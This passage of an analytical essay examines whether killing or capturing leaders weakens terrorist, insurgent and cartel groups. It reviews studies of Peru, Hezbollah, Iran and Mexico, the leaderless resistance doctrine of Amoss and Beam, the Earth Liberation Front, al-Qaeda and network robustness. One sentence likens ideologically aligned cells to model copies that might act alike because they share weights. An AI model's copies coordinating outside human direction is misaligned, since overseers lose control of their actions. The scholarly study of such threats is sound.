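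The group survived the loss of a leader who was important by Freeman's own standard. His theory allows for such failures, so this case doesn't refute it, but that allowance makes the theory hard to test. Only the collapse of a group after it lost an unimportant leader would count against the theory, and observers would then be tempted to conclude that the leader had been important after all. Freeman tries to prevent this by judging each leader's role without using evidence of what happened after the removal.

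### Peru, Lebanon and Iran

Freeman and Jordan draw opposite conclusions from the case of the Shining Path. Peruvian police captured Guzmán and several senior lieutenants on 12 September 1992 and seized a computer with information on 23,430 members. According to Freeman, police arrested 200 members within days, more than 1,000 within weeks and 7,000 within two years. They caught twelve of the nineteen members of the central committee in about three months. At least 3,000 more members surrendered after Guzmán called for peace from prison, armed peasant communities inflicted defeats on those still fighting, and violence fell sharply.

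Freeman attributes this to the loss of an inspirational leader. Guzmán's followers had treated him almost as a god, and the government showed him on television in a cage, wearing prison clothes.

Jordan argues that the Shining Path withstood the arrest of its leader, Guzmán, in 1992. At the time, she says, the group had an organized bureaucracy and a lot of local support, and Guzmán's version of Marxism had become so established that it no longer depended on him. She dates the significant fall in the group's activity to the 1999 arrest of his successor, Oscar Ramírez Durand, by which time it had lost many members and much of its structure.

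Jordan is right that the group continued to exist after 1992. But if it was already in decline by 1999, the loss of most of its central committee is an obvious possible cause. The peasant militias also suggest that its local support was less solid in 1992 than she implies. The police captured an archive along with Guzmán, which weakens Freeman's case. If Guzmán had died in a car crash and the computer had stayed hidden, most of the arrests might never have happened. The computer also complicates Jordan's argument. Records help an organization run without its founder, but Price warns that they can also give the state the knowledge it needs to destroy the group.

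Hezbollah is the clearer example of an institution that can replace its leader. Israel killed its secretary general, Abbas al-Musawi, in February 1992, and Hezbollah's governing council chose Hassan Nasrallah to succeed him. Nasrallah led the group for thirty-two years. Freeman cites al-Musawi's killing as a case where losing a leader did not hinder the group's ability to attack Israel.

In September 2024 Israel killed Nasrallah as well, and a few days later his likely successor, Hashem Safieddine. By the end of October the council had appointed Naim Qassem, the longtime deputy leader. The succession procedure had worked again, but Hezbollah was in far worse condition than in 1992. In November it accepted a ceasefire, although it had insisted that it would keep fighting until the war in Gaza ended. By then Israel had also killed many of Hezbollah's commanders, detonated thousands of the group's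 pagers and invaded southern Lebanon, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from losing Nasrallah. The case does show that a group can fill a post quickly without recovering what its previous holder could do.

Iran had more elaborate arrangements before its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed on 28 February 2026. Under its constitution, the Assembly of Experts, an elected body of clerics, chooses a new leader. Until the Assembly decides, a council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior jurist takes over the leader's duties. The Assembly had already handled one succession, in 1989, when it chose Khamenei the day after Ruhollah Khomeini, the republic's founder, died.

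Iran had also planned for a break in communications. Under a doctrine known as mosaic defense, the provincial commands of its Revolutionary Guards are supposed to keep fighting on their own if an attack cuts them off from Tehran. The doctrine is evidence of what commanders intended, but it doesn't establish how any particular unit behaved after Khamenei's death. Outside observers can't tell from a missile launch alone whether the unit was following standing orders or a new leader's instructions.

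A state is a weak test of theories about clandestine groups. It has taxes, barracks, courts and a published order of succession, so it can plan openly for a leader's death, which Price thinks terrorist leaders are afraid to do at all. In his policy summary, he lists state regimes with drug cartels among the organizations against which decapitation has largely failed. Iran's arrangements are good evidence that planning for succession is possible, but most armed groups couldn't copy them without exposing their members to arrest.

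### Leaders who hold their followers back

A group that survives losing its leader may be more dangerous than before. Section leaders, cell commanders and ordinary fighters don't necessarily want what the leader wants, and he may have spent much of his time restraining them.

Max Abrahms, a political scientist at Northeastern University, has made the most sustained argument that militant groups attack civilians more after losing leaders. *Leadership Matters* (Abrahms and Mierau, 2017) used Johnston's method of comparing successful and failed attempts to kill leaders, both in Afghanistan and Pakistan and in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. In both regions, groups that had lost leaders became far less discriminate, shifting their violence from military targets toward civilians.

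A shift of this kind doesn't have to mean more attacks on civilians. If a group carries out 100 attacks a year, 20 of them on civilians, and after its leader's death carries out 40 a year, still with 20 on civilians, the civilian share rises from 20 to 50 percent. The shift could also happen without any loss of restraint, because soldiers are harder to attack than civilians and a group that has lost its best planner may no longer be able to attack them. Abrahms and Mierau considered several mechanisms and found the strongest evidence for one in which the killings empowered lower-level members who had fewer scruples about harming civilians.

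Abrahms and Philip Potter had already set out that mechanism in *Explaining Terrorism* (2015). They treat it as a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of acting through subordinates who have their own interests. They argue that foot soldiers have stronger incentives than leaders to harm civilians. This is plausible, since a fighter can build a reputation with an easy massacre, while the leader has to deal with the resulting loss of public support.

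Their evidence comes from three sources. Among militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa, those without centralized leadership were more prone to attack civilians. In the tribal areas of Afghanistan and Pakistan, violence became much less selective after drone strikes weakened groups' leadership. In a case study of the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group, they argue that it turned to terrorism during the Second Intifada, the uprising that began in 2000, because pressure on its leaders left low-level members free to do what they already wanted. The regional comparison matters most for groups that never had a leader, because it doesn't depend on a leader being removed. It is also the easiest to doubt, since groups with and without central leadership probably differ in many other ways.

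The argument depends on the leader being more moderate than his followers, and sometimes he isn't. In Northeastern University's *Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS* (2022), Abrahms makes an exception for the Islamic State, which he calls "maximally extreme". Killing its leaders could hardly lead to anything worse. In the Armed Islamic Group, another exception, Zitouni and Zouabri purged rivals and broadened the group's definition of who was a legitimate target, and the massacres of civilians in early 1997 came from the leadership.

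Some of the violence after a leader's death is deliberate. Jordan notes that Hamas retaliated for the killing of Yahya Ayyash in 1996 with several attacks that caused many casualties. Revenge like this requires a working organization, so a rise in attacks can indicate either that a group has lost control of its members or that it is still in control.

### What happened in Mexico

The most detailed evidence about violence after a group loses its leader comes from drug cartels. In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón began a military campaign against Mexico's cartels that focused on capturing their leaders. More than 60,000 drug-related murders followed over the next several years. His critics blamed the captures, while his defenders replied that the government had intervened where cartels were already fighting.

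*The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) describes four ways in which removing a cartel leader could increase violence. His subordinates may fight over the succession. Rival cartels may attack because the weakened group's territory is easier to take. Local cells that used to answer to him may turn to kidnapping and extortion. And the cartel may attack the state, either as a warning or in the hope that the government will blame a rival.

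They counted 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the government captured or killed between December 2006 and December 2010. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they built a "synthetic control" for each affected municipality. This is a weighted average of municipalities where no leader or lieutenant fell, chosen so that its past homicides match those of the real one as closely as possible. If *w*ⱼ is the weight given to comparison municipality *j*, and *Y*ⱼ is the number of homicides there, the estimate of what would have happened without the capture is

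*w*₁*Y*₁ + *w*₂*Y*₂ + … + *w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The match covered each of the six months before the capture and the five years before those. The two sets of municipalities followed similar trends until the capture, which counts against the defense that violence was already rising faster in the places where the government struck.

Police classifications of drug killings are unreliable, so the researchers used death certificates. They used homicides of males aged 15 to 39 as a stand-in for fighting between cartels, because these tracked the government's count of cartel killings best. In the six months after a leader's removal, these homicides rose by 36.5 percent relative to the synthetic control, and homicides in the rest of the population rose by 34.0 percent. A simpler comparison, limited to municipalities where a leader had been removed, gave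 similar increases of 31.2 and 33.9 percent.

These averages come from only 13 municipalities that lost a leader, and the standard errors imply 95 percent ranges of roughly 7 to 75 percent for the young men and 6 to 70 percent for everyone else. For the next six months, the estimates were 19 percent for the young men and 34 percent for everyone else, neither statistically significant. The estimate for everyone else hardly fell, so the study doesn't show whether the danger to them passed or the data became too sparse to detect it.

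Removing a lieutenant had no significant effect in the municipality where it happened, but it did in neighboring municipalities with a port, airfield, freight rail crossing or northern border crossing. By the government's count, the rise in cartel killings over the first six months was about 52 percent greater there than in other neighboring municipalities. This fits the idea that rivals attack a weakened cartel to take its routes.

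Calderón and colleagues attribute the violence against the general population to cells that cartel leaders no longer control. This is more of an inference, because death certificates record a victim's age and sex but not who killed him. Age is also an unreliable sign of cartel membership, since a gunman can be 45 and a shopkeeper who refuses to pay extortion can be 25. Their explanation also assumes that senior figures had wanted to limit attacks on civilians, probably because the attacks hurt the long-distance drug business.

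A separate study, *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2015), supports the main result. Lindo and Padilla-Romo used data on where each cartel operated and when kingpins were captured. They found large, sustained increases in homicide where a capture took place and smaller increases elsewhere. The first major military operations of the drug war did not themselves raise homicides, so the arrival of troops is less likely to explain the effect. In this study, however, working-age men account for most of the additional deaths, and domestic violence did not respond to the captures, which fits war between cartels better than a general breakdown of order.

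### When groups break up, and when violence falls

Competition between the pieces of a broken group is a separate problem from the loss of restraint. A leader may have kept the peace with outsiders as well as among his own followers. In *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown*, Blair, Horowitz and Potter (2022) found that militant groups' alliances were more likely to end after one of the groups lost its leader, especially if he was its founder. No court will enforce an agreement between illegal groups, so it depends heavily on each side trusting the other's leader to keep his word, and a successor does not inherit that trust.

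When a group breaks up, it can become weaker while the conflict gets worse. If a cartel of 1,000 men splits into five, each new group can do less than the original, and perhaps none can run an international smuggling route. But the five groups form ten pairs of potential enemies where there were none before, and each group needs a new source of income. The state may count the original cartel as defeated even though residents see more violence.

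*How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence*, also about Mexico, argues, however, that removing leaders should weaken criminal organizations and so reduce violence for a time, before the groups fragment. Calderón and colleagues found that violence increased, most clearly in the first six months. The difference could be partly due to who was removed and how. A research overview by the Mexico Violence Resource Project concludes that killing leaders leads to more violence than arresting them, and that removing mid-level figures may reduce violence in the short term. It also reports that beyond some threshold, further fragmentation may not increase violence.

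Political groups give more support to the optimists. Insurgent attacks fell after successful removals of leaders in some of Johnston's analyses, the Shining Path's violence declined after 1992, and what remained of Aum renounced violence and apologized for its past. Calderón and colleagues think cartels may differ from terrorist and rebel groups in this respect. A smuggling route is worth just as much to a cartel's rivals after the cartel loses its leader, whereas Aum had no market share for rivals to take over.

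The increase in violence is therefore most likely where the leader had been restraining his followers, or where others want what his group controls. It is least likely where the leader was the main source of the violence, or where the group had no close competitors. Most of the studies don't measure these conditions directly, so this is an interpretation of the pattern across cases, which none of them tested.

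### Who can agree to stop

Killing a leader may also remove the only person who could end the fighting by agreement. A settlement needs someone to accept terms on the group's behalf and someone to make the other members comply, and the same person often does both. Freeman credits Gerry Adams with shifting the Provisional IRA's ideology toward accepting political means, first alongside violence and eventually in place of it. A less respected figure who proposed this would have risked being denounced as a traitor.

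Guzmán still had enough authority in prison that more than 3,000 members surrendered when he appealed to them, a result few military operations could have matched. Those who followed Ramírez kept fighting. A imprisoned leader's followers can also suspect that his captors dictated the message. Still, Peru had someone to make the appeal only because the police had taken Guzmán alive. After they arrested Ramírez in 1999, several people claimed the leadership, and none could unite the factions. A government seeking peace would then have had to negotiate with each of them.

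Bargaining with many factions is harder than bargaining with one, even if every faction is fairly reasonable. If each of *k* factions independently keeps an agreement with probability *p*, the chance that all of them keep it is *pᵏ*. With ten factions and *p* = 0.9, that chance is only about 35 percent. Real factions aren't independent, which probably makes matters worse, because one that breaks the truce gives the others a reason to break it too. A leader with real control can make the agreement more likely to hold by punishing violators himself.

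Hezbollah could accept a ceasefire in November 2024 because, despite its losses, it still had leaders whose decision its fighters would generally follow. When a group has no such leaders, the government has to make offers to individuals instead, such as amnesty or a shorter sentence. Peru's 3,000 surrenders suggest that such offers can work on a large scale, though those members could cite their founder's word to justify giving up. Without that justification, the people who accept are likely to be the least committed, and those who remain will be harder to persuade.

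## Leaderless resistance: the doctrine and its record

A few militants have argued that armed groups should have no leaders from the start. Their doctrine, leaderless resistance, dates from the early Cold War, and its author meant it for use against the Soviet Union.

### Amoss, Tommasi and Beam

Ulius Louis Amoss, who invented the doctrine of leaderless resistance, served in the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, and later ran a private intelligence organization. In the 1950s he complained that the CIA was organizing resistance in Eastern Europe along old hierarchical lines. According to Amoss, Soviet-bloc security services kept penetrating the cells that had contact with American agencies or émigré groups, and they tortured and sometimes executed the members. He wanted the United States to spread ideas instead, and to let people in countries such as Poland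 form their own cells. He thought the ideas would in time produce leaders for the resistance.

Louis Beam, a Texas Klansman who had fought in Vietnam, turned the idea against the US government. He published an essay on it in a Klan newsletter in 1983 and a revised version, *Leaderless Resistance* (1992), in his own magazine. The revised version says Amoss first wrote on the subject on 17 April 1962, but Amoss was dead by then. Archives West, a catalogue of archives in the western United States, lists condolences to his widow from 1961. Amoss apparently wrote his essay in 1953, and his organization's newsletter, which his widow edited after his death, ran a reworked version in 1962. Beam was most likely citing that version.

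Beam also says that Amoss was mainly worried about a communist takeover of the United States. The sociologist Joosse (2014), in *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare*, instead connects the pamphlet with Amoss's efforts against communism in Eastern Europe, which fits his complaints about the CIA. Joosse finds it striking that an essay from 1983 mentions computers as a way to spread news. That detail may come from the revision, since the 1992 text also refers to events of 1987 and 1991. Either way, Beam was an early computer user who helped set up an online bulletin board for Aryan Nations, a neo-Nazi organization, in 1984.

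Between the two versions, the government tried to convict much of the movement's leadership at once. A grand jury indicted Beam and 13 others in 1987 for conspiring to overthrow the government, according to *Louis Beam*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which had taken Beam's Klan group to court in 1981. A jury acquitted Beam and his co-defendants in 1988. Readers of the revised essay had good reason to think that belonging to an organization was dangerous.

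In *Leaderless Resistance* (1997), Jeffrey Kaplan, a scholar of the far right, traces the doctrine's use as a terrorist method in the United States to the National Socialist Liberation Front, a neo-Nazi group that Joseph Tommasi led in the early 1970s. The group is a surprising origin because it had a well-known leader. Kaplan credits Beam with the first comprehensive definition. His account doesn't conflict with Amoss's claim to the idea itself.

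### Beam's argument

Beam's case rests on three premises:

1. In a hierarchy, an informer can destroy everything below him, so one near the top can destroy the whole organization.
2. Cells with no links to one another cannot betray one another.
3. People in the same movement share an outlook, so cells that follow the same public events will act alike without orders.

He concludes that separate cells can fight a government that would easily crush an organization.

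Informers and captured records can ruin a hierarchy, as the French showed in Algiers and the Peruvian police showed with Guzmán's computer. An organization can address this weakness by dividing into cells without getting rid of its leaders. Beam admires the communist cell system, in which members of one cell knew almost nobody in the others and a headquarters directed them all. He claims that at least six secret communist cells operated in wartime Washington and that investigators broke up only one. He calls leaderless resistance "a child of necessity" and rejects the communist system for his own movement because it needs money, organization and outside support, none of which his movement had.

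Garfinkel calls a movement's adoption of the doctrine "an admission of failure". He sees it as a last-ditch way to keep a struggle alive when a movement lacks broad support and fears infiltrators. Kaplan later took a similar view in *No Longer Alone* (2022), writing that the radical right adopted Beam's strategy by necessity and that the strategy became practical only with the spread of personal computers and the internet. But if only weak movements choose leaderless resistance, their poor results can't show that the doctrine made them weak. The studies of leader removal have the same selection problem.

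The claim that unlinked cells cannot betray one another is close to true by definition, and a simple calculation shows what the separation is worth. Suppose a movement has 20 cells and the police have a 10 percent chance of catching any one of them in a given year. If each captured cell can lead the police to all the others, the chance that the movement is exposed within the year is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

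Suppose a movement has 20 cells and the police catch two in an average year. If the cells know nothing of one another, the other 18 carry on. This isolation doesn't make any single cell harder to catch, though, and the movement shrinks unless two new cells form each year.

People inside a cell can still betray each other. In January 2006 US prosecutors brought a 65-count indictment against eleven members of a cell known as "the family", over arsons and attempted arsons between 1996 and 2001 that the prosecutors attributed to the Earth Liberation Front (ELF). A former member had secretly recorded conversations with the others for the FBI. The separation between cells may still have protected other people who acted in the ELF's name.

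### Can ideology replace orders?

The premise that cells will act alike matters most, because without it Beam's doctrine would produce only scattered crimes. It also matters most for AI. Beam expected people to act alike because they shared an ideology, and copies of a model might do so because they share weights. Yet he barely defends the premise, calling it "certainly true" that everyone in a movement has the same general outlook and reacts in similar ways.

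Beam's evidence is the committees of correspondence, which American colonists set up before the Revolution. He says the committees had no central direction but resisted the British in remarkably similar ways. He also says they passed information from colony to colony, which makes them a network of linked peers rather than a set of unlinked cells. The colonists later created a Congress and an army with a commander in chief. Their example suggests that local groups can act alike if they communicate, but that this was not enough to win a war.

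Beam also treats four claims as one. Members must want the same thing, hear the same news, draw the same conclusion from it, and then do something that helps the cause. If each claim held independently for 80 percent of cells, only about 41 percent would act as he predicts.

Leaderless movements often lack even a shared aim. Earth First!, an environmental movement that Dave Foreman and five friends founded in 1980, had far better conditions for agreement than isolated cells do. Its supporters read the same journal and met at national gatherings, and Foreman had told them that action mattered more than doctrine. Joosse describes how they fell out anyway. Within a few months in 1981 and 1982, the journal went from printing four letters an issue to thirty-one, many from readers who disagreed with the leadership. One later meeting had 23 proposals under discussion at once. The movement finally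 split between people like Foreman, who wanted to concentrate on wilderness, and others who tied wilderness to social justice. They also disagreed about whether sabotage that could injure loggers was acceptable.

People who share a main enemy may still attack other groups. GNET (2022), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a gunman who attacked the gay community even though he considered Jews his main enemy. He said he had "dabbled in all sorts of ideologies and movements" before he settled on antisemitism at 15, after two attacks by other white supremacists. Those attackers' example helped radicalize him but didn't determine his target.

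Imitation is nevertheless the best mechanism Beam's doctrine has. He says people will act when they feel the time is right or take their cue from those who acted before them. Garfinkel explains how this could work through the news. The media report some attacks widely and ignore others, so sympathizers copy the ones that got attention. When someone in the ELF attacked an SUV dealership, others learned that such dealerships were a possible target, without having to agree on a plan or know who had gone first.

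But the movement doesn't control which examples people see, or how the press presents them. Joosse studied 62 *New York Times* articles about the ELF and found that its spokespeople had trouble getting their ideological message across. A spectacular attack can also repel the people it was supposed to inspire. Timothy McVeigh hoped the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, would start a revolution, but it produced widespread revulsion. Kaplan doesn't classify McVeigh as a case of leaderless resistance, partly because it is unclear whether he knew Beam's essay.

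Even if every cell reacted to an event in the same way, the cells would not be coordinated. Twenty of them might all choose the same target. A campaign usually needs people to do different things in a particular order, and cells can't work out from a shared ideology which part is theirs. Researchers have tried to measure this and other drawbacks of decentralization. Walter Laqueur, a historian of terrorism whom Joosse quotes, thought the strategy might work for sporadic violence but was hardly practical for a sustained campaign.

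### The Earth Liberation Front

The far right wrote the doctrine, but radical environmentalists used it more. The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) appeared in Britain in 1992, reportedly when some Earth First! members refused to give up illegal tactics, and by 1997 people were acting in its name in the United States. It had no membership, so people carried out arson or sabotage on their own, and some sent statements to a press office, which published them but denied any part in the acts.

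An FBI official told Congress that the ELF and the Animal Liberation Front had committed about 600 crimes since 1996, causing more than $42 million in damage. Joosse attributes a nearly identical total to the ELF alone, but the testimony that Garfinkel quotes covers both groups. In 2005 another FBI official called eco-terrorism and animal liberation terrorism the leading domestic terrorist threat. A research consortium counted only 50 ELF attacks between 2001 and 2011. The counts presumably differ because the sources covered different periods and defined attacks differently.

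A few fires caused a disproportionate share of the damage. One at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in 1998 caused $12 million, more than a quarter of the FBI's total. Another, at an unfinished apartment complex in San Diego in 2003, caused about $50 million, more than the FBI's estimate for the preceding years. Members of "the family" later pleaded guilty to the Vail arson, so people who had organized together for years carried out the ELF's best-known attack.

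Joosse first argued in *Leaderless Resistance and Ideological Inclusion* (2007) that the ELF encouraged so many attacks partly because its supporters did not share an outlook. Earth First! members had to face their disagreements whenever they met, whereas ELF supporters never met as a group and had to agree only that the destruction of nature should stop. They could be anarchists, pagans or conservatives. Secular activists could treat the name as an acronym, and those drawn to myth could think of themselves as elves.

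Some of the people caught had shallow environmental commitments. Craig Marshall, who went to prison for an attack on a car dealership in Oregon, told a reporter that his early beliefs were more anti-authority than pro-environment. Jeffrey Luers, who was convicted with Marshall, said anarchism and animal rights had radicalized him first. A reporter wondered whether three teenagers who pleaded guilty to arson conspiracy in 2001 were devoted activists or just young vandals.

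This contradicts Beam's premise without hurting the ELF, because burning a building requires much less agreement than overthrowing a government. Joosse's evidence is weaker on whether the lack of leaders caused more attacks. It comes mainly from public statements, the history of Earth First!, and the few members who were arrested, who may have been more careless or less committed than the rest. He can't show how many attacks the same people would have carried out under a leader. Joosse also partly revised his view in the 2014 thesis, writing that many ELF members had turned out to share the outlook of the anti-globalization movement.

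Nobody can be sure which attacks belong in the record, either. Garfinkel points out that an arsonist seeking revenge or an insurance payment could blame the ELF, and that the ELF could claim a fire it had nothing to do with. Either would add to its reputation and might encourage real supporters. A conventional group can say with some authority that an impostor's attack was not its own, but nobody could say for certain who was acting for the ELF.

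The ELF's published guidelines required supporters to take every precaution against harming people or animals, and Garfinkel, writing in 2003, found no recorded case of anyone being hurt in an action the ELF had claimed. This may show that a written rule can restrain people even when no leader supervises them, which would be an important exception to the findings of Abrahms and his colleagues. But the record may also be misleading, because supporters claimed attacks only afterwards and could have stayed silent about one that killed somebody.

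Neither Garfinkel nor Joosse credits leaderless resistance with achieving a movement's larger aims. Garfinkel thinks it can sustain property damage and occasional killings but can't bring political change, which requires organizing and making decisions. A leaderless movement also has no means of ending the violence once its aims have been met. People who lose their enthusiasm leave, but others may still join after reading what they wrote. In principle the ELF could have no supporters for years and then revive when somebody discovered its website.

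### Supposed lone actors

Some attacks that look like the work of one person turn out to have an organization behind them. Counting them as leaderless resistance credits the doctrine with the work of ordinary groups that hid their leaders.

An attacker who seems to act alone may have an organization behind him, as two attacks by Islamists suggest. El-Sayeed Nosair murdered the extremist rabbi Meir Kahane in New York in 1990, and police thought he had acted alone. Garfinkel notes that 47 boxes of material from Nosair's apartment linked him to an international movement planning further attacks. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab was alone when he tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, but there is evidence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen organized the attack.

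The most effective campaign in Garfinkel's study also had organizers. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty set out to close a British animal-testing company, and between 2000 and 2002 the company lost major shareholders, its commercial bank accounts and its insurer. The campaign said it had no official members and did not organize illegal acts. Garfinkel concludes that the campaign only looked leaderless, because somebody had to obtain confidential documents, run its websites and announce protests to its mailing lists. His comparison covers only a few movements, but it suggests that coordinated pressure on one company achieved more than scattered fires.

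In *The White Power Movement From Reagan to Trump* (Wiener, 2019), the historian Kathleen Belew says that leaderless resistance was meant to frustrate infiltration and prosecution, but that its most damaging legacy was to hide the movement itself. She describes a coalition of Klansmen, neo-Nazis and skinheads that has existed since the late 1970s, which the public mistakes for a series of unrelated gunmen.

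People can belong to the same movement without anyone directing them. Joosse cites a study of 119 lone actors, which found that 68 percent had read literature from a wider movement and 59 percent had written letters or made public statements to explain their beliefs. These figures show influence, which the doctrine predicts, but not orders. Nidal Hasan, who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, had emailed Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher linked to al-Qaeda, but al-Awlaki hardly replied. Nobody seems to have directed Hasan, though a reporter could truthfully say that he had been in contact with al-Qaeda.

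Some later attacks may fit the doctrine better. In *The Strategy of Violent White Supremacy Is Evolving* (Defense One, 2019), the extremism researcher J. M. Berger called leaderless resistance a failed approach but saw something much like it emerging among white supremacists, who were taking their lead from many people instead of one or two prominent figures. He added that it was too soon to say whether the attacks would ever amount to a resistance.

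### Had al-Qaeda become leaderless?

A 2008 dispute about al-Qaeda involved the same confusion between inspiration and direction. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued in his book *Leaderless Jihad* that the main threat no longer came from al-Qaeda's central organization. The first wave of members had fought the Soviets in Afghanistan, and the second wave, who joined in the 1990s, had received training and direction from the organization. After 2001, he wrote, a third wave of local groups imitated the earlier ones but planned their own attacks. The 2004 Madrid and 2005 London bombings are prominent examples.

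Sageman thought such groups would limit themselves. Al-Qaeda could no longer choose its recruits, since anyone could claim to be fighting for it, and its leaders could give only vague instructions through the mass media. The attacks therefore didn't form a coherent strategy. He warned that an overly aggressive campaign against the movement could bring it new recruits just as it was dying out.

Bruce Hoffman, a historian of terrorism at Georgetown University, replied in *Foreign Affairs* that Sageman was treating leaderless groups as the entire threat and al-Qaeda's organization as irrelevant. Sageman answered that Hoffman had ignored the subtleties of his argument. They disagreed partly because of definitions. In 1998 Hoffman had written that violence counts as terrorism only if an organization with an identifiable chain of command carries it out, which leaves little room for leaderless terrorism.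 After Fort Hood he relaxed this definition, saying that al-Qaeda had a new strategy of motivating people outside any chain of command, which would mean that its leaders wanted leaderless attacks.

Later evidence weakened Sageman's account of the London bombing in particular. Two of the four bombers had spent time in Pakistan beforehand, and al-Qaeda released their farewell videos. The documents US forces took from bin Laden's house in 2011 are more mixed evidence. In letters that Joosse summarizes, bin Laden advised al-Qaeda's North African branch on how to transfer money and even told it to plant trees as cover from aerial surveillance. He asked for Anwar al-Awlaki's résumé and refused to let the Somali group al-Shabaab use al-Qaeda's name. He also worried that other groups had damaged the name so badly that it might need replacing.

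Al-Qaeda's senior figures disagreed about what to do with such groups. One wanted to disown any that acted in al-Qaeda's name without consulting it, another wanted to embrace them as a way to grow, and bin Laden preferred to advise them without a formal union. The disagreement implies that the leaders didn't control everyone who used the name but hadn't given up trying. The US government selected the published letters from about 6,000 documents, so the letters can't show how often anyone obeyed bin Laden. But they show that al-Qaeda still had a center in 2011, which is closer to Hoffman's position, and that its control was limited, which is closer to Sageman's.

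The next major jihadist threat, the Islamic State, had commanders and territory. It organized the attacks in Paris in November 2015, and its spokesman, al-Adnani, also publicly called on sympathizers to attack on their own. An organization can therefore encourage leaderless violence without becoming leaderless itself. Abu Musab al-Suri, an al-Qaeda strategist, had earlier treated leaderlessness as a stage, as Amoss did. He recommended attacks by individuals and small autonomous groups only to wear down the enemy before an open struggle for territory.

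### Informal leaders

Bin Laden was a formal leader whose influence outsiders misjudged. Other groups have no formal leader, but some members lead anyway. Jo Freeman, an American feminist and political scientist (not the Freeman who studied terrorist leaders), argued this about the women's movement in her early 1970s essay "The Tyranny of Structurelessness". Many women's groups had rejected formal leadership because they associated it with domination. She argued that any group that meets for long enough develops a structure, and that refusing to have a formal one only prevents members from seeing who has power. Friends who talk outside meetings settle matters among themselves, and the group can't vote them out because it never elected them. The press also picks spokeswomen for groups that won't choose their own.

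Jonathan Purkis, an ethnographer who attended Earth First! meetings in Manchester, observed something similar. The group was hostile to authority and kept no minutes, and its meetings wandered. Yet someone from what he called the core group would usually spread the mail on the floor and announce what needed discussing. That person gave no orders but had considerable influence over the agenda.

Jo Freeman's argument applies less directly to unlinked cells. People who never meet can't form a clique that runs the whole movement, although one or two may dominate each cell. Across cells, influence goes to whoever has an audience. Garfinkel notes a suggestion that the real leader of such a movement could be an author or public figure who names broad aims and types of target but takes no part in attacks. He suspects that Beam wanted this position for himself. Beam had been a state leader in the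 Klan and was an "ambassador at large" for Aryan Nations. The SPLC reports that The Order, a terrorist group formed by some of his friends, circulated a document naming him as the future civilian leader of the western United States.

Leaders of this kind provide some of what Freeman, the scholar of terrorism, calls inspiration, and little or no operational guidance. They can state a goal and suggest an enemy, but they can't assign tasks, move money between cells or punish someone who goes too far. They may not know who their followers are. Removing them therefore disrupts no chain of command, and their writings remain available. The ELF's press office passed from Craig Rosebraugh and Leslie James Pickering to an anonymous successor, and the statements continued. Beam gave his last public speech in 1996 and has written only occasionally since, but the radical right still reads his essays.

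## What a network gains and loses by having no hub

Beam wanted cells to give up both their leaders and their links to one another. A group can give up one without the other, and a group of ten people is enough to show what is lost in each case.

Suppose one member is a hub and the other nine communicate only through him. This arrangement is a star. The hub is one link away from everybody, and any two of the others are two links apart. Of the 45 possible pairs, 9 are at a distance of 1 and 36 at a distance of 2, so the average distance is

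(9 × 1 + 36 × 2) / 45 = 1.8 links.

If the police arrest the hub, the other nine can't reach one another, but if they arrest anyone else, the remaining nine can still communicate.

If the ten members form a ring, each is linked to two neighbors. From any member, two others are at each distance from 1 to 4 and one is at distance 5, so the average distance is 25/9, or about 2.8 links. Removing any one member leaves the other nine connected in a line, with an average distance of about 3.3 links. If the ten have no links at all, the group loses only the member removed, but its members can never pass a message to each other.

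Linking everyone to everyone else seems to solve both problems, but it takes 45 links, and anyone the police arrest can identify all the others.

| Arrangement | Links | Average distance | Largest connected part after the worst single loss | Others a member can identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 (the hub: 9) |
| Ring | 10 | 2.8 | 9 | 2 |
| All linked | 45 | 1.0 | 9 | 9 |
| Unlinked | 0 | no contact | 1 | 0 |

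### Random and targeted losses

The largest connected part of a network is the largest group whose members can all reach one another, directly or through others. Network researchers remove members one after another and track the size of this part, *S*, as a fraction of the original network. Losing the hub cuts *S* from 1 to 0.1 in the star, while losing any one member of the ring cuts it to 0.9.

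The star holds together slightly better than the ring when arrests are random, even though arresting its hub disconnects everyone else. Suppose the police arrest two members at random. The star's largest connected part then has 6.6 members on average, because the police catch the hub only one time in five. The ring's has 6.2, because two arrests usually split the ring in two.

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási found the same contrast in simulated networks of 10,000 members and 20,000 links. In one network, every pair had the same chance of a link, so most members had about four links. The other was "scale-free", meaning that most members had few links and a handful had very many. They grew it by adding members one at a time, and a newcomer's chance of linking to any existing member was proportional to the number of links that member already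 had.

Removing a random 5 percent of the scale-free network's members left the average distance between members unchanged, because most members have few links. Removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled that distance. The even network responded about the same to both kinds of removal. Albert and colleagues also tracked the share of members in the largest connected group. The scale-free network broke into small fragments once they had removed about 18 percent of its members, starting with the best connected. Under random removal, its largest group only shrank as members dropped off one by one. They estimated that the even network broke apart at about 28 percent.

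That last figure looks too low for random losses. Removing a random fraction *f* of the members leaves the survivors with an average of 4(1 − *f*) links each. In the standard theory of random networks, a large connected part survives as long as this average is above 1, which is true until *f* reaches 75 percent. If so, a network without hubs also withstands random losses well, and the article is wrong to present this as a special strength of scale-free networks. The danger of a targeted attack on hubs doesn't depend on the disputed figure. *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) notes that the robustness of scale-free networks is famous well beyond the field, while several caveats have received much less attention.

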